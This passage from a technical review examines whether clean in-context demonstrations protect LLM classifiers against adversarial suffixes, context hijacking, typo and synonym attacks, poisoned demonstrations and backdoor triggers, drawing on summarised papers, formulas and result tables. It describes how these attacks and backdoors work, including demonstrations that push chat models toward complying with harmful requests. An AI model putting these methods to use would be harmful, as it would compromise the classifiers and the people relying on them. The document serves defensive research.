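Each demonstration contributes its label, weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. Suppose two numbers describe each review, one for praise and one for complaint. One demonstration is (1, 0) with label +1, the other is (0, 1) with label −1, and the scaling factor η is 1. A new review at (1, 0.2) scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is positive. A suffix that adds 1 to the complaint value moves the review to (1, 1.2) and lowers the score to −0.2.

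Repeating both demonstrations once changes the attacked score to −0.4. If the formula averages over the demonstrations instead of adding them up, the score stays at −0.1. The answer is wrong in either case, because the suffix works through what the demonstrations taught the model, that complaint indicates a negative label.

If the suffix changes a third number that is zero in every demonstration, the score stays the same, because the demonstrations gave that number no weight. But a real model starts with nonzero weights. If those weights respond to the third number, the gradient step leaves that response unchanged, because the step changes the weights only along directions that occur in the demonstrations. An attacker could therefore exploit a weakness that the demonstrations don't cover.

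Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, apply the same idea to language models. With the softmax removed, the output of attention for a query vector q is

output ≈ (W₀ + ΔW) q

where W₀ comes from the tokens of the input and ΔW from the demonstrations. A suffix is part of the input, so it contributes to W₀, and the demonstrations add a separate term without removing that contribution. Real attention differs here in a way that could favour the defender. Because softmax weights sum to one, demonstrations compete with the suffix for attention and may reduce its share.

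On six classification datasets, Dai and colleagues compared demonstrations with fine-tuning on the same examples. Demonstrations corrected more than 85% of the answers that fine-tuning corrected. The two methods changed the attention outputs in only weakly similar directions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 0.23 for a 2.7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's accuracy on SST-2 was 92.7% with demonstrations and 73.9% after fine-tuning, a large gap that weakens the claim that the two processes are equivalent.

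Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, found that demonstrations and gradient descent changed the output probabilities of LLaMA-7B differently. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis for real models.

If demonstrations act as updates, a good example might offset bad ones. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) approximates the total change in a model's internal state as the sum of the change from many misleading examples and the change from one corrective example. The two changes cancel only if they point in opposite directions and are about equally large. Chen and colleagues chose their corrective example to oppose a known kind of misleading example, but an operator who picks four ordinary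 film reviews has no reason to expect them to oppose a particular suffix.

### Context hijacking

*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies context hijacking, in which true statements placed before a question lead the model to a wrong answer. GPT-2 correctly gives tennis as Rafael Nadal's best sport. But the 12-layer version answers "basketball" when the question follows two copies of a true sentence about his weakness at basketball. The 24-layer version makes the same mistake after eight copies, and the 36-layer version after eleven.

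In the theory, an input is a list of d random numbers, labelled +1 or −1 depending on which side of a boundary it falls. Each task has its own boundary, but all the boundaries lie near a common average, which the model can memorise. Every training prompt contains n correctly labelled random examples.

The test prompt contains N copies of one misleading example and no ordinary ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues construct this example by moving the test input to the nearest point on the boundary and giving it the opposite label. They treat this label as correct because a point just across the boundary would have it.

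They prove that a linear-attention model with L layers can carry out L steps of gradient descent. The settings that work best on the training prompts start from the memorised boundary and use a step size proportional to 1/(nL), apart from logarithmic factors. With those settings, the error on the test prompt satisfies

error ≤ c₁ − c₂ [1 − k·Nd/(nL)]^L

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and k stands for further constants and logarithmic factors. The bound gets worse with more misleading examples and better with longer training prompts or more layers. It applies when n is at least roughly Nd. If N is below about n/d^1.5, the misleading examples have almost no effect.

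Depth helps little in this formula. If k·Nd/n is 0.5, the bracketed term raised to the power L is 0.50 with one layer and 0.60 with eight, and it stays below 0.61 however many layers are added. Making the training prompts ten times longer raises it to 0.95 with one layer. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so it does not prove that deeper models make fewer mistakes. The GPT-2 results suggest that they do, but the deeper versions are also larger in other respects.

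In experiments with trained linear-attention models, accuracy fell towards 50% as the number of misleading copies grew. It fell more slowly for deeper models and for those trained on longer prompts. Adding more ordinary, correctly labelled examples raised accuracy.

In the result on context length, n is the number of examples in each training prompt. An operator cannot change it by editing the prompt, so the result does not support adding demonstrations. A model trained on long prompts gives each example little weight, so a few misleading examples hardly move it from the boundary it memorised, and four clean demonstrations would hardly move it either. The model resists hijacking because it relies more on its memory than on the prompt, not because good demonstrations outweigh misleading ones.

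### Bounds on the damage

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, come closer to the mixture of clean and misleading context that an operator might face. They study linear regression with N examples in the prompt, where an attacker can move the inputs of the last M examples by a distance of up to ρ each. The labels and the test input stay clean. For linear-attention models that have gone through adversarial training, they prove a bound of the form

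expected squared error ≤ C·S·(1 + Mρ²/N²) + C′

where C and C′ are constants, and S depends on the model's embedding matrix and the strength of the perturbations in training. If M stays the same and N doubles, the attack's term falls to a quarter. This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that clean demonstrations dilute a disturbance. But N is also the length of the prompts in training, so the bound compares models trained at different lengths. It does not describe one fixed model that receives more and more demonstrations.

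The bound appears to understate how quickly the error grows with M. In this model, each altered example can shift the prediction by an amount proportional to ρ/N, and an attacker can make all M shifts point the same way. The squared error from the attack then grows with M²ρ²/N², not Mρ²/N². The unspecified constants may hide the difference, but it matters for long prompts. If the attacker alters half of the examples, the damage stays about the same however long the prompt is, so adding clean examples helps only when the operator can add them faster than the attacker can alter them.

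*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier version of the analysis, which adds altered examples after N clean ones instead of altering existing examples. Its bound depends on the square root of the number of altered examples at test time, divided by the number in training. The result is about how to train a robust model, so it offers little to an operator who can change only the prompt.

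Stronger disturbances require more demonstrations. In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) derive a bound for linear attention in which the number of extra demonstrations needed grows with the square of the disturbance's strength, so doubling the strength quadruples that number. Their disturbance is a shift in the whole distribution of tasks, which is very different from a few tokens added to one document.

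*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) has a result that may be more relevant to suffixes. It considers a model that classifies points from two overlapping clouds in d dimensions. Without an attack, a single demonstration is enough to get close to the lowest possible error when d is large. If an attack removes almost all of the distance between the clouds, the best model needs a number of demonstrations proportional to √d. The lowest possible error in this theorem depends on the strength of the attack, which suggests that the attack changes the test input and not just the demonstrations.

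More demonstrations help in that setting because they locate the boundary more precisely, and the attack leaves little room for mistakes. But they cannot reduce the error below the level the attack makes unavoidable. The weaker cue-like suffix in the film-review example was similar, in that the altered review still favoured the correct label and more certainty about the rule helped.

### From linear models to real suffixes

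Most of these bounds limit how far an attacker can move each example. Fu and colleagues justify the limit by noting that a real attacker has to choose from a finite vocabulary. This makes the number of possible changes finite, but each change can still be large, because replacing one token with another can move the embedding a long way.

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, show that replacing a single example lets an attacker force any output from a one-layer linear-attention model trained on regression. The model adds up contributions from all the examples and has no way to limit or discard an outlier, so one sufficiently extreme example can overwhelm any number of clean ones.

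Anwar and colleagues found that GPT-2-style models, which keep the softmax and have many layers, were also vulnerable to this kind of attack. But attacks that succeeded on the linear model failed when transferred to the GPT-2-style models. The two kinds of model evidently process examples differently, even when they solve the same regression tasks, so exact rates from the linear model, such as 1/N², are unlikely to hold for a commercial classifier.

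Where the attack occurs is probably a bigger problem. In the hijacking theory and in both analyses of adversarial training, the attacker changes the examples and leaves the test input clean, whereas an adversarial suffix is attached to the test input. The suffix may still act partly like a misleading example, because the model attends to it as it does to any other part of the prompt. Clean demonstrations could dilute that part of the effect, but they would not dilute a change in how the model interprets the document.

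Varying the number of demonstrations could help separate these possibilities. If a suffix acts like one misleading example among many, its effect should shrink as the operator adds clean demonstrations. If it acts like evidence about the document, its effect should level off or grow. Soor and colleagues tested only zero and four demonstrations, too few settings to distinguish the two patterns.

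## Tests with more demonstrations, retrieved demonstrations and other altered inputs

Several research groups have varied the number and choice of demonstrations, though they tested typos, reworded text and other changes instead of a learned suffix. Demonstrations helped most when the instruction was altered. When the input was altered, adding ordinary demonstrations made little difference on average, but demonstrations that resembled the input helped somewhat.

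### Altered instructions

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, a set of tests first released as PromptBench, altered the instruction and left the demonstrations and input clean. Their seven automatic methods add typos, swap words for near-synonyms, append irrelevant text to the instruction or imitate phrasing translated from another language. They tested six models, from the 0.8-billion-parameter Flan-T5-large to GPT-4, with no demonstrations and with three drawn at random from the task's training set. Their measure is the share of performance lost:

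drop rate = 1 − (performance with altered instruction / performance with original instruction)

A fall in accuracy from 0.80 to 0.60 is a drop rate of 0.25. The table shows average drop rates for instructions that describe the task. In QQP, the model classifies whether two questions are duplicates. WNLI is a small set of sentence pairs whose labels depend on what a pronoun refers to.

| Dataset | No demonstrations | Three demonstrations |
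|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| QQP | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| MRPC | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| RTE | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| WNLI | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Average of all 13 datasets | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompts are more robust on every dataset, but demonstrations hardly helped on RTE and did not help on WNLI with these instructions. The averages also combine very different results across models. Vicuna-13B lost 69% of its performance on average, while UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, lost 8%.

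Demonstrations probably help here because they repeat much of what the instruction conveys. If typos garble "Decide whether the review is positive or negative", three solved reviews still show the task and the labels. Demonstrations don't repeat the input, so they can't make up for a damaged review in the same way. They also come between the instruction and the input, which moves an altered instruction further from the answer. An adversarial suffix comes after the demonstrations, so they cannot separate it from the answer.

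The two methods that append irrelevant text are the closest to a suffix attack. They lowered performance by 11% to 12% on average, compared with 31% to 33% for the two that swap words. But they choose from fixed phrases or random strings, a much weaker search than the one that produces a learned suffix. The comparison between zero and three demonstrations averages over all seven methods, so it doesn't show whether demonstrations helped against appended text in particular.

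According to *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), Gu and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern. Their instruction-tuned model was fairly robust to changes in the instructions when the prompt included demonstrations, but sensitive to those changes when it didn't.

More recent results are less favourable. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered multiple-choice questions without changing their meaning and tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several open Llama and Qwen models. Word-level changes included typos and split words. Without demonstrations, the most damaging word-level change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5.

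Romanou and colleagues also padded prompts with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end. They report that padding was particularly harmful in few-shot prompts, where it lowered performance by up to 27%. This figure does not show how much harm the demonstrations added, because it is a maximum and padding lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance by an average of 21.6 points even without demonstrations. Demonstrations may add harm by establishing a regular format, which the padding then breaks.

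Demonstrations made the ranking of the open models more stable. The correlation between the rankings before and after padding with quotation marks or line breaks was 0.63 to 0.67 without demonstrations and 0.73 with them. But all the models can become less accurate while keeping their order, so the more stable ranking is not evidence of higher accuracy.

### Edits to the input

Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, ran tests closer to a suffix attack, with clean demonstrations and an altered input. They compared several ways of choosing eight demonstrations for LLaMA-2-7B on six classification datasets. Ordinary demonstrations are chosen at random, while retrieved demonstrations are the training examples that a search tool ranks as most similar to the input. BM25 ranks examples by shared words, and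 SBERT and Instructor compare embeddings of whole texts.

The nearest-neighbour method (kNN-ICL) also uses the labels of similar training examples outside the prompt. It stores the model's output for each training example and finds the stored outputs closest to the one for the new input. It then combines their labels with the model's prediction:

score(y) = 0.8 × P(y | prompt) + 0.2 × (share of neighbours labelled y)

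Suppose an attack has lowered the probability of the correct label to 0.45, but three of the four neighbours have that label. The label's score is (0.8 × 0.45) + (0.2 × 0.75) = 0.51, so the classifier still answers correctly. With two labels, the classifier answers wrongly if the model gives the correct label a probability below 0.375, even when all four neighbours have that label. The attack can also change which neighbours the method finds, because the method searches for them using the model's output on the altered input.

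The three attacks in these tests are TextBugger, which mainly introduces typos; TextFooler, which swaps words for others with similar embeddings; and BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to suggest replacements that fit the context. Each searches for damaging edits to a single input by checking how they change the classifier's answer. The attack success rate here is the share of clean accuracy that the attack removes, calculated in the same way as Zhu and colleagues' drop rate. The last column gives the average change from ordinary demonstrations.

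| Eight demonstrations | Clean accuracy | TextBugger | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Change in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9% | 53.6% | 55.7% | 67.7% | |
| Nearest-neighbour | 80.0% | 52.7% | 53.1% | 63.9% | −2.4 points |
| Retrieved, BM25 | 81.4% | 49.6% | 52.0% | 62.9% | −4.1 points |
| Retrieved, SBERT | 83.2% | 49.8% | 51.5% | 63.5% | −4.0 points |
| Retrieved, Instructor | 82.6% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 59.8% | −4.9 points |

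All three retrievers reduce the damage, but the attacks still remove at least half of the classifier's accuracy on average. Accuracy under attack rises from 33% with ordinary demonstrations to 39% with those Instructor retrieves, and part of that rise comes from higher accuracy on unattacked inputs.

The benefit of Instructor ranged from zero on MR, a set of film reviews, to 10 points on CR, a set of product reviews. Results with ordinary demonstrations also depended on which ones were randomly selected. On CR, accuracy under TextBugger had a standard deviation of 7 points across three selections, so an advantage of 5 points on any one dataset could be due to chance.

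The nearest-neighbour result is doubtful because the paper's figures for CR are inconsistent. The main results give attack success rates of 20%, 39% and 59% for the three attacks. The detailed results give an attacked accuracy of 29.4% under all three, which would mean a success rate of 68% for each. If the detailed results are right, the method's average attack success rate is 61%, slightly worse than the 59% for ordinary demonstrations.

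Yu and colleagues also ran every attack with 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations. These are accuracies under attack, averaged over the three attacks:

| Number of demonstrations | Ordinary, six datasets | Retrieved (Instructor), six datasets | Ordinary, RTE | Ordinary, TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.5% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 32.8% | 35.4% | 13.5% | 24.5% |
| 8 | 33.4% | 38.7% | 10.7% | 30.6% |
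| 16 | 34.1% | 40.0% | 7.3% | 39.9% |

Going from 2 to 16 ordinary demonstrations raises attacked accuracy by less than two points. The gain comes entirely from TREC, where the model sorts questions into six types. Without TREC, average attacked accuracy falls from 34.2% with 2 demonstrations to 33.0% with 16. Two demonstrations can show at most two of TREC's six labels, so more demonstrations probably help there by showing the model the missing labels. Clean accuracy on TREC also rises, from 70% to 84%.

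On RTE, clean accuracy rises from 68% to 74% as ordinary demonstrations increase from 2 to 16, but accuracy under attack halves. An operator who chose the number of demonstrations by testing on clean data would pick the more vulnerable prompt. Accuracy under attack falls far below chance because the attacks repeatedly edit each input to make the model answer wrongly. The edits usually leave the correct label recognisable. Yu and colleagues asked students to label 100 edited RTE examples for each attack, and the students got 82% to 87% right.

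With retrieved demonstrations, by contrast, the average rises by 7 points as the number of demonstrations increases from 2 to 16. Without TREC, the average for the other five datasets still rises, from 34.3% to 39.1%. The choice of demonstrations therefore seems to matter more than the number. Every prompt had at least two demonstrations, so these tests cannot show whether any of them does better than a prompt with none.

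### Why similar demonstrations might help

Yu and colleagues suggest that typos and synonyms exploit what the model learned in training, and that related examples add knowledge about the task. The linear formula that weights each demonstration in proportion to its similarity to the input gives a more specific explanation.

Suppose three numbers describe each review: praise for the acting, praise for the music, and complaints. The input praises the acting and the music, so it is (1, 1, 0). A positive demonstration that praises only the music, (0, 1, 0), adds 1 × 1 = 1 to the score for "positive". One that praises both, (1, 1, 0), adds 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. If an edit hides the praise for the music, the input becomes (1, 0, 0). The first demonstration then adds nothing, but the second still adds 1. Similar demonstrations share more features with the input, so an attacker has to alter more of it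 to remove their influence.

Retrieving similar demonstrations only works if similar texts tend to have the same label, and on RTE they often don't. One retrieved prompt that Yu and colleagues print has four demonstrations about the same statement, two labelled true and two false, because their passages differ. SBERT raised average attack success on RTE from 85% to 88%. But BM25 lowered it to 74%, so this explanation doesn't cover every result.

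Retrieval may also look better in these tests than it would in practice. In the examples that Yu and colleagues print for the three attacks, the demonstrations are the same before and after the input is altered. This suggests that the retriever searched with the original input, which an operator under attack would not have. Searching with the altered input could return less suitable demonstrations.

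Retrieval also makes a classifier more dependent on its demonstrations. Yu and colleagues found that when an attacker altered the demonstrations instead of the input, attack success was 1 to 6 points higher with retrieved demonstrations than with ordinary ones.

### Demonstrations that do not match the input

Hatanpää, Smith and Kumar (2025), in *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification*, tested whether demonstrations that are unlike the test texts reduce accuracy. They used six families of open models and drew the demonstrations and test texts from sources that differed in subject area, in dialect or in whether the texts were adversarial. Accuracy was significantly lower than when both came from the same source, and it fell further as the number of demonstrations grew.

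Zero-shot prompts that described the kind of text to expect were more accurate than few-shot prompts with mismatched demonstrations, and as accurate as few-shot prompts with demonstrations from the right source. Because the zero-shot prompts both left out the mismatched demonstrations and added a description, this comparison does not show how much harm the demonstrations did. Accuracy also fell with each increase in the number of mismatched demonstrations, which is more direct evidence of harm.

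An operator can write such a description only after identifying how the incoming text differs from ordinary text, which is feasible for a dialect but harder for an unknown suffix. A general warning is not a reliable substitute, since telling the commercial classifier Jev to treat documents as untrusted had mixed results.

### The same text in different tokens

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, left every character of the input in place and changed only how it was divided into tokens. A model normally receives "revolution" as one token, for example, but its vocabulary also allows "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten demonstrations and tested it on seven multiple-choice tasks. These are average accuracies:

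| Demonstrations | Question split as usual | Question split at random |
|---|---|---|
| Split as usual | 73.0% | 66.3% |
| Split at random | 71.8% | 69.8% |

With ten ordinary demonstrations, the drop was 6.7 points. Splitting the demonstrations at random reduced it to about 2 points but slightly lowered clean accuracy.

The difference was larger when Steger and colleagues searched for the most damaging split of each question, using five demonstrations on a task about the letters in words, which is unusually sensitive to tokenisation. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 18.8% with ordinary demonstrations, and to between 45% and 51% with demonstrations split in various random ways. Demonstrations can therefore help considerably when they contain the same kind of variation as the attacked input. Ordinary demonstrations left the model highly vulnerable, although the experiment had no zero-shot prompts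 to compare them with.

An attacker who can only submit text cannot use this attack directly, because the operator's software decides how to split that text. The results are better evidence of which demonstrations help than of how dangerous the attack is.

### How much applies to suffixes

Differences between the experiments explain some of the apparent conflict between these results. Zhu and colleagues found that demonstrations from the same dataset as the input helped when they could replace information lost from the instruction. Hatanpää and colleagues found that demonstrations from the wrong source did harm. Yu and colleagues altered inputs from the same dataset as the demonstrations, and found that adding more demonstrations had little average effect unless a retriever chose them.

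The choice of measure explains some of the remaining disagreement, since a smaller drop in accuracy need not mean higher accuracy under attack. On CSQA, a set of common-sense questions used by Steger and colleagues, randomly splitting the question lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 63.0% with ordinary demonstrations. With randomly split demonstrations, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 63.8%. Compared with ordinary demonstrations, the split ones therefore raised accuracy on altered questions by only 0.8 points and lowered it on ordinary questions by 6 points. The drop rates of Zhu and colleagues have the same limitation.

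The experiments of Yu and colleagues and of Hatanpää and colleagues most resemble a suffix attack on a few-shot prompt, because they also alter the input and leave the demonstrations clean. Neither gives much reason to expect a few random demonstrations to protect a classifier. Their results are compatible with the four-shot suffix experiment, in which demonstrations reduced the damage in fewer than half of the comparisons.

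The effect of retrieval is harder to predict. Retrieving similar demonstrations might help more against a suffix than against typos and swapped words, because a suffix leaves all of the original input for them to match. But an attacker can tune a suffix to add strong evidence for the wrong label, and the demonstrations' similarity to the rest of the input may not outweigh it.

The suffix would also become part of the retriever's query. In a short review, ten added tokens could be a large share of that query, and an attacker who knew the retriever might choose tokens that bring up demonstrations with the wrong label. The same tokens would probably affect the search less in a long document.

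The attacks also differ in strength. Yu and colleagues searched for new edits for every input, with the demonstrations already in the prompt, while Soor and colleagues applied one fixed suffix to all inputs. The per-input search could overwhelm a modest protective effect that would still matter against a fixed suffix. When Yu and colleagues reused edits made on one model against others of similar size, most of the attacks reduced accuracy on RTE by only 15% to 40%. These tests are closer to the transfer setting in which demonstrations might help, but they did not vary the number of demonstrations.

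## Clean demonstrations added to altered ones

An attacker who can change the demonstrations can put attack text in more places than one who can only add a suffix to the input. A prompt with eight demonstrations has eight such places, and each can hold a different suffix. Altered demonstrations also affect every document that the operator classifies with the prompt, while a suffix on one document affects only that document.

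Adding demonstrations to a prompt that already contains altered ones can strengthen or weaken the attack, depending on who supplies them. If the attacker alters the new ones too, the attack text grows with the prompt. Clean demonstrations from the operator may offset the altered ones, and several research groups have proposed this as a defence.

### More demonstrations for the attacker to alter

In the attack by Zhou and colleagues, which adds suffixes to the demonstrations, the aim is to make the model answer "positive" whatever the review says. Every label stays correct. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on SST-2, from the 2025 version of their work:

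| Altered demonstrations | Negative reviews, clean accuracy | Negative reviews, under attack | Positive reviews, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.0% | 73.4% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 91.6% | 8.2% | 99.2% |
| 8 | 81.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

With eight altered demonstrations, the model calls every review positive.

Every demonstration in these prompts is altered, so adding demonstrations also adds attack text. The additional text helps only an attacker with an effective search method. A simpler search without gradients cut the same model's accuracy on negative reviews from 86.0% to 53.0% with two demonstrations, but only from 91.6% to 88.4% with four, and did not lower it with eight.

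The trend also reverses in one of Zhou and colleagues' tests on AG's News, a set of news articles on four topics. The attack pushed LLaMA-7B towards the answer "tech". The model's average accuracy on the other three topics was 7% with four altered demonstrations and 29% with eight. The researchers overlook this result when they conclude that more demonstrations make the attack easier.

Wang and colleagues found a more consistent trend with typos and swapped words. They tested three models on four datasets with one, four and eight altered demonstrations. Attack success, the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, rose with each increase in demonstrations for all 12 pairs of model and dataset. Accuracy under attack fell with each increase for every pair except LLaMA-7B on SST-2. They limited the changes per demonstration, so adding demonstrations again allowed more editing in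 total.

That attack searches for new edits for every input, so the attacker has to know the input in advance. Someone who tampers with a shared prompt needs edits that work on inputs nobody has submitted yet. Wang and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B by finding edits that worked on a small group of inputs and trying them on others. The results were more mixed:

| Dataset | Share of clean accuracy lost, one demonstration | Four | Eight |
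|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 73% | 77% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 15% | 33% | 41% |
| TREC | 22% | 41% | 50% |
| RTE | 20% | 14% | 10% |

On SST-2, accuracy under attack barely changed, from 56% with one demonstration to 55% with eight. The gap between clean and attacked accuracy grew because clean accuracy rose from 67% to 94%. Additional altered demonstrations clearly made the attacked classifier worse only on TREC.

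*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who controls only part of the collection from which an operator draws demonstrations, and who doesn't know the operator's model, the test inputs or the number of demonstrations. The attacker uses an open model to find small changes to demonstrations, including short suffixes, that distort that model's internal states. The method lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 10%.

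One bad demonstration can lower accuracy even when the others are correct. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave one demonstration in each prompt an answer that followed the wrong rule. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58, and models still lost accuracy when seven of eight demonstrations were correct. On an arithmetic task, 81% of Qwen3-4B's new errors followed the wrong rule, so the model had mostly adopted that rule instead of failing at random.

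These tasks are a hard case because the models could do them only with demonstrations. A model that can classify film reviews without demonstrations may depend less on any one example.

### Clean demonstrations before or after

The defence that Zhou and colleagues propose keeps the altered demonstrations and adds a few clean ones from the same task, either before or after them. They measure its success by the recovery rate, the share of the lost accuracy on negative reviews that it restores:

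recovery rate = (accuracy with defence − accuracy under attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack)

For Llama-3.1-8B on SST-2, four altered demonstrations lower accuracy on negative reviews from 91.6% to 8.2%. Clean demonstrations placed before them raise accuracy to 41.8%. The recovery rate is (41.8 − 8.2) / (91.6 − 8.2), or 40%.

The table shows four models' accuracy on negative reviews from SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, another set of film reviews. Recovery rates are in brackets.

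| Model and dataset | Clean | Under attack | Clean ones before | Clean ones after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, SST-2 | 93.8% | 2.0% | 56.0% (59%) | 33.8% (35%) |
| OPT-6.7B, Rotten Tomatoes | 93.1% | 0.0% | 60.6% (65%) | 18.6% (20%) |
| Vicuna-7B, SST-2 | 81.4% | 19.0% | 69.6% (81%) | 17.8% (0%) |
| Vicuna-7B, Rotten Tomatoes | 80.5% | 6.7% | 70.4% (86%) | 6.2% (0%) |
| LLaMA-13B, SST-2 | 88.0% | 13.4% | 68.4% (74%) | 13.2% (0%) |
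| LLaMA-13B, Rotten Tomatoes | 92.1% | 2.4% | 74.7% (81%) | 18.8% (18%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 91.6% | 8.2% | 41.8% (40%) | 43.8% (43%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Rotten Tomatoes | 95.7% | 33.8% | 74.5% (66%) | 72.8% (63%) |

Putting the clean demonstrations before the altered ones works better in seven of the eight cases. Average recovery is 69% in this order, compared with 22% when the clean ones come after, which recovers nothing in three cases. Even with the better position, Llama-3.1-8B still misclassifies more than half of the negative reviews in SST-2.

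The recovery rate ignores positive reviews, so a defence that made the model answer "negative" every time would score above 100%. Adding clean demonstrations in front did not have this effect, as accuracy on positive reviews stayed above 92% for every model. For Vicuna-7B on Rotten Tomatoes, average accuracy over both classes returned to 82.8%, close to the clean accuracy of 83.2%, though the model still leaned towards "positive".

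Zhou and colleagues compared adding clean demonstrations with using a filter that deletes unusual words. On Vicuna-7B, the filter recovered 73% to 78%, nearly as much as putting clean demonstrations in front, but it recovered nothing on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Do clean demonstrations act as anchors?

Zhou and colleagues describe the clean demonstrations as anchors that guide the model back to the task. They support this with the example of LLaMA-7B, which gives most of its attention to the first demonstrations in the prompt, so clean demonstrations receive that attention if they come first.

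In their other experiment, clean demonstrations worked better after the altered ones, although this account implies that the front should be better in general. The altered demonstrations in that experiment push chat models to comply with harmful requests. Attack success, the share of requests that the model doesn't refuse, was lower with the clean demonstrations after the altered ones in all 24 combinations of model, attack and number of demonstrations. For Vicuna-7B with four altered demonstrations, it fell from 97% to 86% with clean ones before and to 4% with clean ones after.

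Recency bias would explain that result. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, also found a strong recency bias when they mixed harmless and harmful examples. The harmless examples weakened the effect of the harmful ones for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, made no clear difference for OLMo-3.1-32B, and slightly increased compliance for GPT-OSS-20B.

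However, tests on GPT-3 and Pythia-1B showed that recency bias also occurs in classification, so it should have favoured the clean demonstrations placed last on film reviews too. Neither attention to the front of the prompt nor recency explains the results of both experiments.

A difference between the attacks might explain why the effect of position differed between the experiments. Because models process text from left to right, clean demonstrations can change how the model represents an altered one only if they come before it. The attacker tunes the suffixes for a particular prompt, and adding text in front may disrupt that tuning. In the experiment on harmful requests, the altered demonstrations also influence the model through their content, because each one shows a model complying. An attack that used such examples without any learned suffix followed the same pattern, so disrupting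 a suffix would not have been enough to stop the attack there, and the position nearest the request may have mattered more.

This is a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why the order made so little difference for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews. Researchers could test it by putting neutral text of the same length in front of the altered demonstrations. If accuracy recovered just as much, the clean demonstrations would be helping by disturbing the attack rather than by supplying evidence about the task.

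### Triggers trained into a model

The defence builds on earlier work on backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare token or a fixed sentence, and then outputs the label the attacker chose. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) put triggers into 10% of the training examples for Llama 2 7B. They then added five clean demonstrations per class to the prompt.

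They chose the demonstrations at random, chose them by similarity to the input, or added a written reason for each label. The table shows attack success on SST-2. This is how often the model gave the attacker's label to inputs that contained the trigger and belonged to the class the attacker wants to hide.

| Trigger | No defence | Random | Similar | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 99% | 17% | 30% | 10% |
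| Fixed sentence | 99% | 60% | 64% | 53% |
| Biblical style | 69% | 38% | 42% | 28% |
| Unusual syntax | 100% | 55% | 61% | 40% |

Demonstrations similar to the input did worse than random ones against all four triggers, although retrieving similar demonstrations does help against typos and swapped words. The defence improved as demonstrations increased from one to five per class. Mixing the classes generally worked better than grouping them, which is consistent with recency bias.

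This experiment resembles a suffix attack on the input, because the demonstrations are clean and the attack text stays in the document. But the trigger works through an association the model learned in training, and changing the prompt's format may weaken that association whatever the demonstrations contain. Mo and colleagues trained the backdoors on prompts without demonstrations. Adding demonstrations later lowered clean accuracy on TREC from 97% to about 90%, and including them in training removed the loss. The same mismatch between training and test prompts could have weakened the triggers, but Mo and colleagues report only clean accuracy for the model trained with demonstrations.

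Examples from other tasks also reduced attack success, which adds to this suspicion. On a backdoored Llama 3 8B, examples chosen from a pool of 28 other tasks lowered the success of the fixed-sentence trigger from 100% to 58%, while random SST-2 examples lowered it to 69%. The examples from other tasks did worse against rare tokens, with attack success at 76% compared with 57% for the SST-2 examples, and clean accuracy fell from 96% to 72%.

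### Triggers planted in the demonstrations

An attacker can also create a backdoor without changing the model. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), the attacker inserts a fixed sentence into some of the negative demonstrations and leaves their correct labels in place. The model learns to associate the sentence with "negative" and then labels a positive review negative when it contains that sentence.

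Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, defend against this attack by adding clean examples. Building on the Bayesian account of in-context learning, they suppose that the model weighs two rules against each other, the real task and the trigger rule. If R is the weight of the task relative to the trigger rule, their limit on the attack is

attack probability ≤ 1 / (R + 1), where R is proportional to p × aᵐ × cⁿ

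Here p is the ratio of the two rules' initial weights, m is the number of altered demonstrations, and n is the number of clean ones. The factor a, which is below 1, measures how strongly each altered demonstration favours the trigger rule. The factor c, which is at least 1, measures how strongly each clean demonstration favours the task.

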